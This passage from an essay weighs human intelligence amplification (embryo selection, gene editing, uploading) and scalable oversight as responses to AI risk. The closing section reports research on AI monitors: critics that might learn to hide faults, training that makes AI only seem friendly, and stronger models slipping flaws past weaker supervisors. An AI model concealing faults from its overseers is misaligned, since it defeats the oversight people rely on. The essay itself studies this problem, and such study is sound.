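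They do not expect a ban to last for ever. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they predict that researchers would eventually find ways to build AI with much less computing, or that somebody would get round the rules. Suppose a superintelligence takes 100,000 chips to build today, and that number halves every two years despite a ban. It would take about 100 chips in twenty years and a tenth of one chip in forty. Inspectors can find data centres, but by then they would have to watch every computer in the world, which they can't do.

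A forty-year halt would also give ordinary researchers forty more years, which might be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that more time would not make researchers less overconfident, especially if they are barred from building the systems that would prove them wrong. That reply holds only if alignment requires getting a theory right with almost no feedback. If researchers can learn most of what they need from weaker models, the plan would give up useful evidence to wait for enhanced people.

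Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on alignment, agrees that people need a plan for what happens after a pause. In *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), he compares a pause without one to bailing out a boat but never mending the hull. He regrets not starting work ten years ago on reprogenetics, his word for choosing or changing the genes of future children. At the time, he was bashing his head "against the AGI alignment problem".

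### Which methods might work

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen wants many people with IQs of about 205, seven standard deviations above average. Fewer than one person in 700 billion would reach that level by chance, and fewer than 700 billion people have ever lived. No IQ test can measure it. He chose this target because he thinks alignment involves philosophical problems that today's population could not solve in the few decades available.

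He calls his numerical ratings of the methods "made-up numbers", so his reasons matter more than the ratings. The table starts with his clear favourite.

| Method | Benson-Tilsen's verdict |
|---|---|
| Germline engineering (choosing or editing the genes a child is born with) | "This is the way that will work" |
| Editing genes in adult brains | Two or three standard deviations at best, because much of the brain's development is over |
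| Linking distant parts of one brain by electrodes | Would probably need over a million connections, while implants have fewer than 10,000 |
| Linking two people's brains | Worth trying because it might need far fewer connections, but the gain is unclear |
| Signalling molecules that make adult brains learn like children's | He has not studied them enough to judge |
| Transplanting neurons grown in a laboratory | Risky surgery, and the new cells might not connect properly |
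| Mind uploading | Harder, more speculative and riskier than modifying a living brain |
| Better software, methods of thinking and teamwork | Hard to improve, because nobody can see or fully understand how people think |
| Drugs, brain training and ordinary brain-computer interfaces | "weaksauce" |

Benson-Tilsen prefers the method that requires waiting for babies to grow up. He argues in the FAQ that adult methods would also take decades, because nobody knows what change would make an adult brain much more intelligent, and each attempt might take a year to yield one result from one volunteer. Geneticists, by contrast, can compare the genes and test scores of huge numbers of people who are already alive. He says he would probably switch to adult methods if somebody funded them on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

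### What embryo selection can achieve now

Parents can already buy the mildest form of germline enhancement. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs, and a laboratory can read each embryo's DNA. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic differences to predict a trait such as height. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026) describes one seller, Nucleus Genomics, which says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits including intelligence.

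The expected gain in IQ depends on how many embryos the parents have and how much the embryos' predicted scores differ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so its variance is 225, and a score that explains 10 per cent of the variance accounts for 22.5. But the embryos are siblings, and *Sibling variation in polygenic traits and DNA recombination mapping* explains that siblings have only about half the genetic variance of the general population. Halving 22.5 gives 11.25, so the embryos' predicted scores have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos should add 1.54 × 3.4, or about 5 points, compared with choosing at random.

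Newer polygenic scores are more accurate. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports one that explains 16.4 per cent of the variance in results on a test of fluid intelligence (reasoning on unfamiliar problems). The table's figures depend on the assumption that both scores work as well among siblings as their overall accuracy implies.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain if the score explains 10% | Gain if it explains 16.4% |
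|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 5.2 points | 6.6 points |
| 100 | 8.4 points | 10.8 points |
| 1,000 | 10.9 points | 13.9 points |

A hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain, because the expected score of the best embryo rises slowly as the group grows. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports a larger figure, a projected difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring embryos, parents who chose the highest would gain about half of it, or 7 points, over an average embryo.

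Even these figures are probably too high for most families. A score can look accurate in the general population partly because it picks up differences in upbringing, but siblings share an upbringing. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* therefore argues that only accuracy within families counts. If a score's effect were 40 per cent weaker among siblings, the gain of 5 points would fall to 3. Scores also tend to work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people in the original studies. The embryo with the highest score may fail to implant, and many couples have fewer than ten embryos to choose from.

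It also takes a long time to find out whether a prediction was right. Researchers develop the scores on people who are now adults, and *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* points out that the same genes may have different effects if the environment changes. For example, a score that predicts success in the schools of 1980 may be less useful for a child who grows up with an AI tutor.

If embryo selection raised a whole generation's average IQ by 5 points, nearly three times as many people would have an IQ above 145. But they would be no more able than people who already work on alignment, and none would surpass Einstein.

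### How enhancement might go further

To get much larger gains, researchers would have to repeat the selection without waiting for each generation to grow up. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom considered turning cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, combining these to make embryos, and selecting again. Benson-Tilsen favours a similar idea that works on the cells from which eggs and sperm develop. He calculates that this could raise an embryo's polygenic score by ten standard deviations. If the score's correlation with IQ is about a third, IQ would rise by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

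That would take an average child to an IQ of 150, 55 points short of his target of 205. To reach the target, researchers would need exceptionally able parents, much better scores, or both. The calculation also assumes that the effects of genes keep adding up far outside the observed range. They may for a while, as they have in farm animal breeding, but nobody knows whether a person with so many rare combinations would be healthy.

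The main technical obstacle is giving the cell's DNA the right chemical marks. These marks control which genes are active as an embryo develops. Eggs and sperm acquire them naturally, but researchers can't yet reproduce them reliably in lab-grown cells. In September 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making 82 human eggs from skin cells. After fertilisation, about 9 per cent developed into early embryos, and all of these had abnormal chromosomes.

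Gene editing could give a child a variant that neither parent carries, but it is harder than embryo selection. Polygenic scores often use variants that sit near the ones that affect intelligence. These are good enough for choosing among sibling embryos, but editing has to change the variants that actually have the effect. It also requires many changes. Suppose each edit adds a fifth of an IQ point and has a 99 per cent chance of working without damage. A gain of 50 points would take 250 edits, and the chance that all of them worked would be about 8 per cent.

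Jonathan Anomaly of the screening company Herasight says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". Some investors are interested in simpler edits. In 2025 the start-up Preventive said it had raised nearly $30 million to study whether embryo editing could safely prevent disease, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman was among its backers.

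### Uploading researchers

Mind uploading would avoid the wait for children to grow up. It is also the only form of enhancement that might match the speed of AI research, because uploaded researchers could think much faster than people.

Uploading a human brain is a long way off. In 2024 a large collaboration published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also doesn't show how the connections change as someone learns, and an upload that couldn't learn would do research poorly.

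Benson-Tilsen thinks uploading would work eventually, but he expects it to take longer than germline engineering and considers it very dangerous. One reason is that the deep brain structures that most shape what people want vary more than the cortex does, so they may be harder to copy. If engineers filled the gaps with whatever made the upload perform well on tests, they might produce a brilliant researcher who cared about the wrong things. An upload could also grow without the limit that a skull places on a biological brain.

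### Whether there is time

A child conceived this month could begin serious research in about 2047. The stronger methods don't exist yet. If scientists needed ten years to make them safe, the first children conceived with them would begin work in the late 2050s. Many forecasters now expect AI to outdo the best human researchers before 2030. Benson-Tilsen concedes that if such AI arrives within 15 years, reprogenetics will be "almost totally useless".

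He gives several reasons to work on enhancement anyway. He doubts that anyone can be so confident about the date, because he thinks today's AI systems got most of their abilities by copying human work and are poor at forming new ideas. That view is harder to maintain now that AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. He also thinks one more person would make a bigger difference to enhancement, where they might be the third person working to speed it up, than to AI safety, where they might be the 3,000th.

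In his most careful argument, he supposes that dangerous AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year. The chance that it has not arrived is then about 13 per cent after forty years and 8 per cent after fifty. If enhancement would save the world, getting it in year forty instead of year fifty would therefore reduce the risk of extinction by about 5 percentage points. If the annual chance is 10 per cent, the reduction is about 1 point.

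The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends almost entirely on the annual chance that AI arrives. At 30 per cent a year, AI is more likely than not to arrive within two years, and the benefit is less than one in a million. Only a long halt can bring the annual chance back down to the level where his argument works. A researcher who had spent years on enhancement before moving to alignment commented on Benson-Tilsen's survey that there was not enough time for even one generation.

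Some funders want to try human enhancement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, set aside $2–4 million in 2026 for "human self-enhancement and empowerment". It hopes that more intelligent people can "keep pace with AI", which is close to Musk's reason for building implants. Yudkowsky and Soares instead want people to stop the race to superintelligence before anyone tries enhancement.

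The halt and the enhancement may also conflict politically. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed germline engineering in an interview with Clearer Thinking about what we can learn about restraint from past technologies. Germline engineering is an encouraging precedent for a halt, because scientists have known how to edit embryos for years and hardly anyone has produced a child that way. But the plan needs governments to give up that restraint on embryo editing while showing similar restraint with AI.

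### Objections to enhancing children

Enhancement might make the danger from AI worse, even during a halt. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen distinguishes "Red" AI research, which uses huge data centres, from "Blue" research, which depends on new ideas and can run on ordinary computers. Governments can find Red research fairly easily, but Blue research is hard even to define. Brilliant people would speed up Blue research most, while the officials enforcing the halt would benefit much less, because much of their work is persuasion and inspection.

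*HIA and X-risk part 1* argues that more intelligent people would also see the danger sooner. If nearly all the most able people said that building superintelligence was suicidal, other researchers would find it harder to reassure themselves. They would also have less excuse for building it if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases.

But understanding a danger does not always stop people from creating it. Von Neumann, one of the models for these future researchers, helped design the hydrogen bomb. The heads of leading AI companies signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and kept building more powerful AI.

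Benson-Tilsen admits that a baby can't consent to enhancement, though he thinks parents could also choose genes for good health and sanity. A harder question is what the child would owe the people who planned its life. Someone conceived to solve alignment might prefer to play the cello, and would have every right to. He proposes offering enhancement widely, so that some of the people who benefit will choose to work on alignment. That is much better than breeding a team for the task, but it requires many more families, and too few of the children might be interested.

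Selecting embryos for one trait can also change another. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* relays a warning from Patrick Turley and colleagues that choosing embryos for educational success, for example, may raise the risk of bipolar disorder. Parents could screen for both, but the embryo with the highest predicted IQ will usually not be the healthiest, so they would have to give up some of one benefit to get the other.

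Medical evidence does not yet support routine use of polygenic embryo screening, even for disease. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* compared choosing embryos by their genetic risk of breast cancer with choosing them by the usual quality grades. The chosen embryos typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and nobody knows whether that would meaningfully affect a child's health. The study did not test intelligence scores, but the benefit of selecting by those is also unknown, because no one has followed the selected children into adulthood.

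Wealthy families will probably benefit first. D'Agostino (2026) writes in *Optimized Offspring* that some are already buying a potential genetic advantage that others can't afford. Public health services could pay for screening, as many already pay for some IVF. Benson-Tilsen thinks society has a strong claim to equal access once the expensive early stages are over. But the children born in those stages would grow up first, and if time were short, a safety plan would rely on them most.

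Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, objects that screening companies pressure parents to help their children compete from the start of life. Equal access would not answer this objection. If every family bought the same 5 points, no child would get ahead of the others. The safety argument is unusual in that it does not depend on getting ahead, because everyone would gain if somebody solved alignment.

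The public may be less hostile to germline engineering than Benson-Tilsen expects when he calls it the most politically contentious method. In *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, Dolan (2026) reports a study in which 61 per cent of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. However, people who want to spare a child from difficulty do not necessarily want to produce a genius, and the study did not ask whether they would approve of 250 edits.

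### Amplifying the supervisor

Most alignment researchers have returned to a different part of the old idea of intelligence amplification. They use AI to extend what a human supervisor can do, without changing the supervisor's brain. This approach, called scalable oversight or amplified oversight, addresses the problem that people can't reward an AI for good work unless they can recognise it. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of an AI that produces a thousand alignment plans. Checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but nobody could check all of them unaided.

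One method is to divide the work. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* imagines a worker who has only 15 minutes for each task, and looks for ways to combine many such short tasks into the answer to a hard question. In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano proposed, AI assistants do most of the short tasks:

1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones.
2. AI assistants answer the easier questions, and the person combines their answers.
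3. Developers train a new AI to give the combined answer directly.
4. The person repeats the process with the new AI as the assistant, and can now start with harder questions.

If each question splits into ten, an answer combines a thousand small pieces of work after three rounds and a million after six. A thousand pieces that are each 99 per cent reliable will almost never all be right, so if the answer depends on every piece, the method needs ways to catch errors as it goes.

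In *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (2018), Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested this on simple computing problems. In one, the system had to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated many times. The teacher knew only how to split the problem, for example by asking where the item would be after 32 shuffles and then where another 32 would take it. The system learned to solve such problems without being given the final answers. But the teacher was a short program standing in for a person, and few real questions are so easy to split.

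Other methods use AI to look for mistakes. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. The model found more errors than paid human reviewers. People working with it found about as many errors as it found alone but reported fewer that did not exist, so a human partner still added something, as people once did in chess.

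Debate sets two AI systems against each other. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they had not read, while two models argued for different answers and quoted from the text. They answered correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the debate. The people did not need to know as much as the debaters, because each debater had a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

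Much of this matches Vinge's proposals in both method and purpose, though the researchers may not have taken the idea from him. He wanted people to guide a computer's search and groups to work with software as a single mind, and he hoped that amplification would let people keep some control as events sped up.

Vinge thought amplified people might become superhuman themselves, but scalable oversight only requires them to judge a machine that remains more able than they are. This aim is more realistic and doesn't create an elite with superhuman brains. Scalable oversight also requires neither surgery nor a twenty-year wait, and the AI helpers improve as AI does.

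The AI tools are less trustworthy than the workstations Vinge had in mind in 1993, which had no goals. An AI critic may have the same faults as the AI it checks, especially if the same company trained both on similar data, and it might learn not to report them. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that training can make an AI seem friendly without making it so. But a critic can be useful without solving alignment, since it may only have to point out a line of code for a person to check.

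Helpers like these may still fall behind. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in several games. When the gap in ability was large enough for the stronger side to win about nine in ten ordinary contests, the supervisor succeeded in 52 per cent of debates but found a flaw hidden in code only 10 per cent of the time. Developers can test human supervisors in the same way, by planting errors and counting how many the supervisors catch with AI help. If the supervisors start to miss most of the errors, the developers have good reason to stop making the AI more capable until the checking improves.
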